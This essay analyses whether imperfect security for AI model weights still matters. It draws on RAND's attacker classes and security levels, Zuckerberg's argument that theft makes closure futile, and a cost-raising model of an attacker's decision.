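# Does imperfect security for AI model weights still matter? The cost-raising and impossibility arguments

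## Model weights, the people who might steal them, and the five security levels

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. During training, a computer runs text, images or other data through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that a large model has billions of weights, which together represent what the model knows. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model.

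Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the best current capability. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access to the outputs. Others, including the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek, publish their weights for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release.

A closed model stays closed only as long as nobody steals its weights. Amateurs, criminal groups, employees and intelligence services may all try. Stopping the most capable of them is among the hardest problems in AI security, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field. The policy dispute is over whether security that a top state can defeat is still worth paying for, or whether the developer might as well publish the weights.

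### What a thief gets

A copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, whereas a thief has to turn most trade secrets into a product. In a letter published in April by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), US senators said that taking weights is closer to stealing a finished product than a blueprint.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND 2024), a report by Sella Nevo and five colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the estimated cost of running a finished model at half a cent or less per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The report names only two things that a thief with the weights still needs, which are computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure the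 weights fit into. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

The computing power a thief needs depends on what they want to do. A model with one trillion parameters (learned numbers), stored at one byte each, would need thirteen data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece just to hold the weights. A criminal group could rent that many. Serving millions of users, or running thousands of copies to speed up research, takes far more computing power, and countries differ widely in how much they have. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Whoever holds the weights also needs engineers who can spread a large model across many chips, keep it running and adapt it. An AI company already has such engineers, but a lone hacker may not.

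The weights of an expensive model can fit on a portable drive. One trillion parameters take up one terabyte at one byte each, or two terabytes at two bytes each. Security engineers call moving stolen data out of the victim's systems exfiltration. Sending one terabyte over a network takes about two and a quarter hours at one gigabit per second, or a little over nine days at ten megabits per second. RAND considered the size of frontier models an advantage for the defender, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice and block than a leak of the architecture, which an engineer can memorize.

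A company that hosts its own model can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it loses this control over a stolen copy. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that whoever holds the copy can retrain the model to drop its safety training, use it to automate AI research or misuse it on a large scale. Models that developers use only internally are also worth stealing, though the same paper judges them no easier to steal than public ones and possibly harder.

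### Theft, release and distillation

A developer can't take back model weights once they have been stolen or openly released. A theft gives them to one party, which often has good reason not to share them, since a spy service that did so would lose its advantage and reveal the break-in. An open-weight release makes them available to everyone, including people who could never have stolen them. Unlike theft, it also brings benefits such as outside research and cheap adaptation to new uses.

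A thief may be able to do more harm with stolen weights than with openly released ones. Closed models are on average more capable than open ones. A developer that plans a release can also test the model first and filter harmful material out of its training data, whereas a thief takes the model as it is and faces none of the legal or commercial pressure that restrains a company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science, makes both points. A thief can also publish the weights, which makes them available to everyone without the developer's consent.

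Distillation differs from weight theft, although news reports often conflate the two. As Helen Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate, it means prompting a model many times and training another model on the answers. Anthropic reported that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges that it judged to be distillation attempts. The weights never left Anthropic's servers. RAND lists distillation as an attack because its report covers mimicry as well as copying, but a developer could secure its weights perfectly and still face distillation.

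### RAND's five classes of attacker

Much of the later debate uses vocabulary from RAND's report. It lists 38 attack vectors (distinct ways to reach the weights or get closer to them) in nine categories. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, abusing stolen credentials, undermining access controls, and bypassing them. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, unusual access to data or networks (wiretaps, for example), physical entry, compromised suppliers, and human intelligence such as bribery and extortion. The vast majority of the 38 vectors have already been used in real attacks on digital systems.

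RAND defined five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, to describe who could carry out which attacks. Each definition gives a rough upper limit on the people, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted the definitions unchanged when it extended the framework from weights to research know-how.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
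|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking tools, no access | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure without access; or, for the insider, significant access | Well-known criminal groups; well-resourced terrorists; industrial spies; disgruntled employees |
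| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest |

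The classes describe operations, so one country can appear in more than one row. RAND wrote that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only a handful of operations. A developer worried about China or Russia therefore has to ask how high a priority its weights are for that state.

The budgets also cover only spending on the specific operation, so they leave out the tools and footholds that a state has already paid for.

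### The five security levels

Each class of attacker has a matching security level, from security level 1 (SL1) to security level 5 (SL5). RAND defines a system at a given level as one that can "likely" thwart the matching operations, or only most of them at SL2 and SL4. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 also has every protection required at SL1 and SL2.

An organisation can meet much of SL1 by using modern platforms and cloud providers properly, with multifactor authentication, access logs and regular updates. That should stop amateurs. SL2, which is meant to stop professional opportunists, requires the developer to store weights only on servers, not staff laptops, to encrypt them, and to bring in outside reviewers. RAND warned that SL2 does not address insiders, who are one of the largest risks to a company at that stage.

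At SL3 the developer must assume that the attacker has unexpected access or knowledge, either as an employee or through a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. The developer reduces the number of people with access to the weights, lets them work only through software that makes copying hard, requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and builds two independent layers of security. SL4 is meant to withstand the standard operations of leading states. The developer isolates the machines that store the weights and installs hardware that limits how fast data can leave them, so the transfer times worked out above apply even to an attacker with a stolen password. SL5 should withstand an OC5 operation.

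These levels are based on expert judgement, and nobody has tested them by measuring how often attacks succeed against AI companies at each level. RAND interviewed 32 people: 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies (eight of them in information security), 6 national security officials, 6 figures from the security industry, 4 independent AI experts and 2 specialists in insider threats. Some of them then scored how feasible attack vectors were for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, though most scored only a minority of the vectors. The published scores are rounded estimates of what RAND called a "center of mass" of opinion, not strict averages. RAND generally assigned a defence to the lowest level where the matching attackers scored above 1 on the attack it addresses, then adjusted the results through further rounds of discussion.

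The experts also agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. The framework is therefore least certain for states, and the dispute over imperfect security is largely about them. RAND presented the levels as a starting point for security teams, not as a complete standard or compliance regime.

### The public record of theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Both statements can be true if a leak doesn't require a break-in, since someone with permission to hold a file can post it.

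Intruders have reached things other than model weights. The safety report mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had no indication so far that he had improperly reached model weights, source code or customer data, according to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, an Arabic summary of a report by the American outlet Vox. The summary also describes ethical hackers who got into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts within 72 hours, and a start-up's founders who reached Anthropic's internal Slack messages in under 12 hours. Reaching messages is far from reaching weights, but both episodes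 show how quickly a small team can get into a company's systems.

An almost empty public record is weak evidence that nobody has stolen weights. Copying leaves the original in place, so the victim won't notice anything missing. Before a theft becomes public, someone has to detect the intrusion, establish that the attacker took weights, and decide to disclose it. RAND noted that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before discovery. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

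A lack of public reports is weak evidence that states have not stolen model weights. Suppose, for illustration, that each theft by a state has a 10% chance of becoming public within a few years, independently of the others. The chance that none of five thefts would become public in that time is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The true chance of disclosure is unknown and could be lower than 10%.

How likely a theft is to become public depends on the thief. An amateur who stole a leading model would probably post it or boast about it, and a criminal group would try to sell it or demand a ransom, all of which tend to attract attention. An intelligence service would use the model quietly. We can therefore be fairly confident that nobody has stolen a leading closed model and put it online, but much less confident that no state has stolen one.

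### How secure developers are now

Developers do not announce which of RAND's levels they have reached, so the available estimates come from outsiders, some of whom campaign for stronger security. In June 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported the findings of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies and had spoken to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The article described the protection against espionage at some top laboratories as pitiful.

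In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Lisa Thiergart said that by her own estimate, most frontier developers were at the end of SL2 and moving toward SL3, a few very advanced ones were perhaps starting on SL4, and some were much lower. Thiergart talks to these companies and co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want US developers to have the option of SL5. She also said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, which falls short of RAND's benchmark for SL2.

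*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a more recent essay that was online by June 2026, rates frontier companies slightly higher, broadly at SL3, which is enough to disrupt criminal syndicates and insiders but not nation-states. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have publicly promised to secure their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

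Accounts from inside OpenAI are a reason for some caution about the higher figure. Five people familiar with the matter told reporters that staff had warned for years about lax controls and that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects, according to The Indian Express. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. One of the reporters' sources said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

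Together, the estimates put the better-protected developers somewhere around SL3, with wide variation below it, and none puts any company at SL5. Money alone will not get developers to SL5 quickly. According to the safety report, a coordinated effort could bring some improvements fairly soon, but securing facilities and the hardware supply chain would probably take years.

### Three positions on the gap

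The impossibility argument is that a determined state will steal the weights anyway, so keeping them closed protects nothing that matters. The cost-raising argument is that security still matters even if a state can beat it, because it makes theft more expensive, riskier and slower, and reduces the number of thieves capable of it. The threshold view is that security yields most of its strategic value only once it can stop top-tier states.

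## The view that weights will be stolen anyway, so closing them gains nothing

The best-known statement of the impossibility argument comes from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. In July 2024 he published an open letter defending open AI models, together with new Llama models. Meta claimed that the largest of them was the first open model to reach the frontier. Much of the letter is about the benefits of openness, such as freeing customers from dependence on one supplier. Zuckerberg makes the argument about theft later, in response to the worry that open models hand American technology to China.

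### Zuckerberg's letter

Zuckerberg wrote that closing models to keep them from China "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies". He argued that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop China from stealing one. TIME quoted his prediction that a world of only closed models would leave "a small number of big companies plus our geopolitical adversaries" with the leading models, while start-ups, universities and small businesses missed out. He also thought that confining American developers to closed models made it more likely that the United States would not lead at all.

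On this account, closure fails to keep out the one party it targets and succeeds in keeping out everyone else.

Open release also gives the weights to criminals and terrorists, whom Zuckerberg discussed in a different part of the letter. He argued that governments and large companies have far more computing power than such groups, so if everyone has models of a similar generation, the large institutions can run more AI and use it to keep criminals and terrorists in check. He did not present this as part of the argument about theft, but that argument depends on it, because theft by a spy service would not by itself give criminals the weights.

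### Andreessen, Musk and Horowitz

The investor Marc Andreessen had made a similar point four months earlier, in an online quarrel with Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor who defended the company's decision to publish less of its research. Hetzner (2024) reported the exchange in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'*. Andreessen said that a modern version of the Rosenbergs, the American couple convicted of passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, could easily pass AI secrets to Beijing. "The conclusion is obvious: OpenAI must be immediately nationalized," he wrote.

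He later explained that he did not want the government to step in. He was mocking the case for closed development, and his remark poses a dilemma for people who make it. They must either stop trusting AI to a company with weak security or admit that they don't really think it is as dangerous as the atomic bomb. This is a fair challenge to the consistency of closed developers, but it doesn't show that publishing the weights would be safe.

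Elon Musk replied to Andreessen that a state could easily steal OpenAI's intellectual property. Musk was suing OpenAI, and his remark was about its secrets in general, not specifically its weights. Ben Horowitz, who runs the investment firm a16z with Andreessen, holds the same view. According to a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a podcast summary, Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals that keeping secrets "was always a delusion". Employees' nationality is poor evidence of spying, and Horowitz's partnership with Andreessen means his agreement adds little independent support. None of the three cited an actual theft of weights.

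### The argument as five premises

Zuckerberg's letter leaves several steps unstated. A full version of the argument needs the following premises:

1. Theft is near certain. A top state that wants a model's weights will get them, whatever the developer does.
2. Theft is prompt. The state gets the weights while the model is still among the best.
3. The thief is the actor that matters most. A rival state is the party that a closed model should chiefly keep out.
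4. The state's copy does about as much harm as an open release would, so everyone else's copies add little.
5. Closure costs other people something that they can't get by paying to use a hosted model.

People draw three different conclusions from these premises, and the conclusions need different amounts of support.

The claim that closure harms allies, which was Zuckerberg's main conclusion, is easier to defend than the other two because it needs only premise 5. A university or start-up may be unable to do with a hosted model what it could do with its own copy of the weights. If so, closure harms it whether or not anyone steals them. Theft matters when we weigh that harm against the benefits of closure, since a stolen model no longer gives its owner an advantage over the thief. The claim also leaves open how to help allies. A developer could, for example, license the weights to selected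 universities or lower its prices.

The claim that security is futile depends on premises 1 to 3. Together they imply that security fails at its main purpose, stopping a rival state. Security might still be worth paying for if it kept out a criminal group or a poorer state. The claim that it is worthless for every purpose therefore also depends on premise 4, that copies stolen by those thieves would add little harm.

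The claim that release adds no risk is the hardest to support because it depends on all of premises 1 to 4. Even if a rival state is certain to steal the weights, it may gain more from a public release than from theft, because every company in that state could then build on them openly.

### Evidence that theft is near certain

Some of the best support for premise 1 comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which keeps its own weights closed. In the 2023 podcast interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Patel asked him whether ordinary company security might be good enough for advanced AI, since the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase still had its bitcoin. Amodei answered that there may be many attacks nobody knows about, in which the thieves quietly use what they took. He thought the evidence fitted better with the rule that "when something is really high enough value, then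 someone acts and it's stolen".

His example was a recent breach in which hackers got into the email accounts of fairly senior US officials through Microsoft, which hosted the accounts. Andreessen's comparison with the bomb rests on the Soviet spies who got inside Los Alamos, the American atomic weapons laboratory, and stole secrets that helped the Soviet Union build its own arsenal quickly. Amodei also conceded in the interview that a state that made stealing Anthropic's weights its top priority would succeed.

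These cases show that states can defeat organisations that try hard to keep them out. They do not show how often states fail, since intelligence services have no reason to announce failed operations. In Patel's example, Coinbase still had its bitcoin, even though thieves had an obvious motive to take it and the exchange would have noticed a theft. One exchange proves little, but the example shows that valuable assets are not always stolen.

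Premise 1 also includes the claim that the state will succeed whatever the developer does, but Zuckerberg's evidence concerns what developers do now. When he wrote that most companies are far from the security that would stop China, he implied that such security exists. His description of the present was reasonable, and two years later outside estimates still put even the better-protected developers at only around SL3. But poor security today is only weak evidence about what developers could achieve with more money and several years of work.

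Some writers agree that the weights are easy to steal but conclude that security should be improved. In *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay from Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner complains that the United States treats its AI secrets like ordinary business software. He thinks they deserve the protection given to the designs of a new bomber, because American investment in AI is worth little if China can steal the weights. An essay in War on the Rocks (2025) repeats the comparison with Swiss cheese and argues for military-grade security.

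The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to keeping weights closed even after a theft. The United States did not publish its bomb designs after it learned that the Soviet Union had stolen them, and there were still many other countries to keep the bomb from. The comparison is imperfect, because a country with a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas stolen weights are close to a finished product. That makes stealing weights more damaging than stealing a bomb design, but it also makes publishing them more dangerous.

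### Evidence that theft is prompt

A theft that is almost certain to happen eventually may still come too late to matter. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has a 30% chance each year of stealing a given model. Its chance of success is about 83% over five years, but only about 16% over the first six months. If better models replace this one after six months, the developer has probably protected it while it was most worth stealing.

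Spies already inside a company could copy each new model as soon as it was finished, without having to break in again. Pablo Chavez, a former head of public policy at Google Cloud, thought Zuckerberg was assuming something like this. In the newsletter ChinaTalk, he compared Zuckerberg's letter with an essay that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published the same month. Altman believed that the United States and its allies could still protect their AI systems from Chinese hackers. Chavez read Zuckerberg as assuming that the hackers were already in and arguing that Americans should keep moving fast enough to stay a step ahead.

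If spies copy every new model at once, building models faster does not create a lead over them. The lead would have to come from something they can't copy, and the obvious candidate is computing power, where the United States is far ahead of China. If theft takes time, moving fast does create a lead, but so does any security that makes the theft take longer.

Zuckerberg has since made statements that fit both answers. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he supported export controls on chips and credited them with slowing foreign developers. He also wrote that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable", because competitors absorb new ideas within months. He was discussing competition between companies and did not mention spies. Still, if a two-month lead is that valuable, security that delays a thief by two months has some value too.

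### How much harm other people's copies add

The immediate replies to the 2024 letter mostly concerned what happens when everyone has the weights. Andrea Miotti, who directs the AI safety group Control AI, told TIME that Zuckerberg admits hostile actors can easily steal advanced AI, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free". Miotti points to a real drawback of release, since thieves no longer have to pay for the theft or risk getting caught. But Miotti does not address Zuckerberg's point that start-ups and universities get the weights too, and so does not rebut the argument about allies.

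Miotti's other objection is more damaging. Zuckerberg relies on large institutions to hold small ones in check, and Miotti replied that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender must succeed every time. A virus can kill within days, he said, but a treatment can take years to reach people. If he is right, a government with a thousand times more computing power than a terrorist group may still fail to stop an attack. The group's copy would then add a serious risk even if a rival state already had the model.

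The strength of this objection depends on the type of harm. Zuckerberg's argument works best for computer security, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. It works worst for biological weapons, where defence includes making and distributing medicines. The objection also assumes that the model is capable enough to help a small group cause serious harm. For a weak model, premise 4 could be true because neither a state nor a criminal could do much damage with it.

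Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told TIME that some of the large institutions are authoritarian governments, which would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power. He added that AI-powered cyberattacks and disinformation are far more dangerous to countries with young institutions and few resources. Zuckerberg's reassurance is strongest for a rich country with plenty of chips. Poorer countries might be unable to defend themselves in the same way, and open release also gives the weights to authoritarian governments that lack the skill to steal them.

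Business interests affect both sides of this debate. Chavez pointed out that OpenAI earns its money by selling access to its models, so it has to protect them. Meta mainly uses AI in its own products and does not want to depend on a supplier that could threaten its advertising business. Each company's view of national security suits its business, which is a reason to check both companies' arguments carefully but does not make either of them wrong.

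### What Meta has done since

Meta's later statements suggest that it sees some risk in open release. Zuckerberg said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in AI's capabilities could make open release unsafe. He was more cautious in July 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to choose carefully which models to open (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*).

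Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without open weights, a first for its frontier models according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. On the same day, Meta published stricter internal safety rules in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Safety may not have been the main reason for closing the model, since Meta was also trying to catch up with its competitors after a lukewarm response to Llama. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg promised at the time to include open models in the Muse family.

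The first ones came in August 2026, when Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of small open-weight models that can run on a laptop (Nolan 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*). Meta had distilled them from the closed Muse Spark. In his August essay, published the same day, Zuckerberg defended openness as a way to spread power and did not repeat the argument that China will steal closed weights. He wrote that if one person had a superhuman AI hacker, they could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use them to repair the flaws and all systems would become safer.

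He also proposed that developers give the US government early access to unfinished models so that it could strengthen critical systems before release, and suggested that the government might need a period of advantage in using the most advanced ones. The government would have no such advantage over a rival state whose spies had copied the models as soon as developers made them. The proposal therefore makes sense only if theft is uncertain or takes time, or if the government mainly needs a head start on weaker attackers.

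On 15 October, Meta released a much larger open model, which has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, according to *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that it can run on two Apple desktop computers, so a small group needs no data centre to use it. Governments can still run far more copies, as Zuckerberg argued in 2024, but the computing power needed for a single copy will not stop many people from running one.

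Meta released Muse Spark Open only after extra safety training and a check against the company's internal risk thresholds, as Chen (2026) reported in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. Those steps would be pointless if release could never add risk. Meta has also kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Alexandr Wang of Meta gave security and performance as the reasons. Security justifies withholding a model only if this keeps it, at least for a while, from someone who would do harm with it.

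## The view that raising the attacker's cost matters even when theft stays possible

Dario Amodei expected that a state could steal Anthropic's model weights if it made theft its top priority, but he did not think this made the company's security pointless. When Patel asked whether Anthropic could keep out a dedicated state, Amodei said it depended on how dedicated the state was. He expected the defences to stop most attacks, including those by a less determined state, but not those by a "super determined" one.

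Supporters of the cost-raising argument also treat security as a matter of degree. They ask how many attackers can beat the defences and how much the theft costs those who can.

### Anthropic's aims and who shares them

Anthropic soon set out similar grades in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules that tie stronger safeguards to more capable models. The policy introduced AI safety levels (ASLs), whose numbers do not correspond to RAND's security levels. For ASL-3 models, which would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, Anthropic (2023) promised security that non-state attackers would be unlikely to beat and that states could not beat "without significant expense". Non-state attackers included hacker groups, terrorists and industrial spies, but not the ten or so groups that have a state's resources or backing.

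In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under ASL-3. The company described the security measures as protection against non-state attackers and said that its first attempt would almost certainly not be perfect. By then its policy excluded state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company from the scope of ASL-3, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical forum post. The company excluded them because it expected the model not to make them much more dangerous, though it still had to confirm this by testing. Anthropic was therefore basing its level of security partly on who could do more harm with the weights, as well as on who could steal them.

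The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets higher security targets for more capable models. If a model could help a person with a basic scientific education make known chemical or biological weapons, its developer should be able to argue that theft would not make individuals and small teams much more dangerous, which calls for precautions against opportunistic thieves. For models that could replace the few hundred specialists able to design new weapons, or automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, which a state's top-priority operation might still defeat.

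Anthropic recommends SL4 to the whole industry but does not commit to following the recommendation alone. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 post, the company explained that some protections it had imagined for later models, such as strong protection against misuse by states, would probably be "difficult or impossible" for one developer to achieve. It does plan ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers.

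If the aim is to limit the spread of a model, keeping it from a hundred criminal groups is useful even if one government gets it. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, described that aim in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, published in late 2023. He said that he spent almost half his time protecting the file that holds the weights. He also said that the company worried more about the technology spreading to dangerous or irresponsible people than about protecting valuable intellectual property, which people assumed was the reason for the security. He had in mind opportunistic criminals and terrorists as well as states.

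This view of security is common outside the AI companies. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, an article by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the goal as making attacks so difficult, expensive or risky that adversaries avoid them or fail. The article is about attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, but the same reasoning applies to theft.

Developers have an interest in this view because it lets them defend security they know falls short. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report on model weights, values partial security but is not satisfied with it. He told VentureBeat that developers were not on track to protect their weights from the attackers who would want them in a few years.

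### Five effects of security that can be beaten

Each extra layer of defence reduces the number of attackers who can steal the weights, because it requires a skill or a kind of access that some of them lack. ARI gives the example of a stolen password, which is not enough if the system also checks the user's device, network and clearance. A thief who cannot pass every check fails, even if the defences did not deter them from trying.

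Amodei told Patel that attacks use up the "very sparse resources" available to states. Good security can force a state to use its best people and rarest tools. If a developer reaches SL4, a leading state has to use one of its few OC5 operations instead of one of the 100 or more OC4 operations that RAND thinks such a state can run each year.

An attacker who has to take more steps is more likely to be caught, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that each step carries an independent 5% chance of discovery. The defender would then catch a four-step attack about 19% of the time and a twelve-step attack about 46% of the time. A criminal who is caught risks prison, and Amodei listed diplomatic consequences among the risks for a state.

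An attacker loses a foothold, tool or agent once the defender discovers it. If the tool relied on a zero-day, the software's maker can fix the flaw for every customer, so the attacker may lose access to many other targets too. These losses can happen even if nobody identifies the attacker.

Security that can't prevent a theft may still delay it by months. By the time the thief succeeds, the developer may have a better model, and others may have caught up with the stolen one.

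Only the first effect depends on keeping an attacker out, since the other four also apply to a state that eventually gets the weights.

### The attacker's decision

A simple rule brings these effects together. An attacker who weighs gains against losses should attempt the theft only if

p × V > C + O + d × L

- p is the chance of success.
- V is the value of the weights to the attacker when they arrive.
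- C is the direct cost of the operation.
- O is the value of what the same team and tools could have achieved elsewhere.
- d is the chance of exposure.
- L is the loss that exposure brings, including burned access.

Better defences reduce the attacker's chance of success (p) and raise the cost of the attempt (C). Delay reduces the value of the stolen weights (V). A state that has to assign its best people to the theft has a higher opportunity cost (O), and better monitoring raises the chance of detection (d).

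The table applies the rule to three imaginary attackers before and after a developer strengthens its security. All the figures are invented.

| Attacker | Security | p | V | p × V | C + O + d × L | Attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | Before | 0.5 | $20 million | $10 million | $2 million | Yes |
| Criminal group | After | 0.02 | $20 million | $0.4 million | $10 million | No |
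| Mid-tier state | Before | 0.6 | $200 million | $120 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Mid-tier state | After | 0.15 | $200 million | $30 million | $60 million | No |
| Top state | Before | 0.9 | $5 billion | $4.5 billion | $50 million | Yes |
| Top state | After | 0.7 | $5 billion | $3.5 billion | $300 million | Yes |

The criminal group would give up even if the attack cost no more than before, because a 2% chance at $20 million is worth only $400,000. The mid-tier state gives up only because its chance of success falls and its costs rise. If its chance of success fell but its costs stayed at $20 million, it could still expect a net gain of $30 million. If its costs rose to $60 million but its chance of success stayed the same, it could expect a return of $120 million, for a net gain of $60 million. To deter an attacker like this, a developer has to make theft both less likely to succeed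 and more expensive.

The top state still attacks, but its chance of failure rises from 10% to 30%. If it keeps trying until it succeeds, and each attempt costs the same, the average cost of a successful theft rises from about $56 million to about $430 million. That increase hardly matters next to a prize of $5 billion. The extra work may matter more, because a state with a limited number of expert teams can carry out fewer thefts of this kind.

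Real attackers do not have such precise numbers. An intelligence service may have no clear idea what a model is worth to its government, and its chiefs may approve an operation for reasons that have little to do with expected value. The rule is useful mainly for showing which changes could alter a decision and in which direction.

Deterrence also depends on what the attacker believes an attack would cost, which is why ARI refers to the "actual or perceived" burden of an attack. A thief may never try because they overestimate the defences, or may try and fail because they underestimate them. Developers therefore have a reason to let people know that their security is strong without revealing how it works. Amodei told Patel that access to the weights required two keys, but he would not say how much he thought a successful attack would cost, because that would invite people to try.

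The prospect of a large enough loss if caught can deter even an attacker who would probably succeed. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google run machines that process Anthropic's weights. In the discussion of *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, one participant thought that executives at these companies could be motivated to steal the weights and would succeed if they tried. Someone replying on Anthropic's behalf said the policy didn't cover this threat and doubted that the companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. A cloud company would have a high chance of success and a low cost of attack, but it could lose far more than the weights were worth if customers learned that it stole from them.

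When the thief is a state, L depends mostly on other governments. A company can detect and report an intrusion but cannot impose sanctions. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that the United States decide how it would respond to the theft of weights and make enough of its plan public to influence potential attackers. The paper aims to change their calculations enough to make attacks rarer and less severe, but does not expect "perfect deterrence".

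The same paper explains why L may currently be low. The United States has not said what would happen to a state that stole weights, so an attacker may expect to get away with it. US agencies can usually identify who carried out a major cyber operation, but they find it harder to offer proof that convinces the public, so the attacker can still deny it. A public warning could also backfire by advertising how valuable and poorly protected the weights are. For now, a developer that improves its monitoring may raise the chance of catching a state without doing much to increase the consequences the state faces.

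### Making theft dearer than training

Amodei told Patel that one of Anthropic's goals was to make attacking the company cost more than training one's own model, and that its head of security liked to ask how much a successful attack would cost. The company had not reached the goal, and Amodei added that reaching it would not guarantee safety, because a thief might have the money to train a model but not the talent. Anthropic's written policy used the looser phrase "significant expense".

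The standard works well against an attacker who could train an equally good model. Such an attacker has no reason to pay more for a stolen copy than it would pay to train its own, so V is at most the cost of training, apart from any benefit of getting the model sooner. If theft costs more than that, it isn't worthwhile even when success is certain.

Against these attackers, the standard is stricter than it needs to be. If the mid-tier state in the table could train its own model for $200 million, it would still give up on theft if an attempt cost $60 million, because it has only a 15% chance of success.

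The standard does not apply to an attacker who cannot train a comparable model. Besides money, training takes many chips, a lot of data and expertise. RAND cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took the equivalent of thousands of years of work on a single graphics chip, and a rumour that its training data exceeded ten terabytes. GPT-4's developers also needed algorithmic improvements that an outsider might not know. A state that cannot buy enough advanced chips might be unable to train such a model at any price, but it could get the far fewer chips needed to run a stolen copy.

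Without theft, that state would have to use a weaker model or none, so the cost of training doesn't limit V, the value of the weights to the state. Suppose training costs $100 million, stealing the weights costs $150 million, and the weights are worth $1 billion to the state. The developer has met the standard because theft costs more than training, but the state would still expect to gain from attacking if its chance of success is above 15%.

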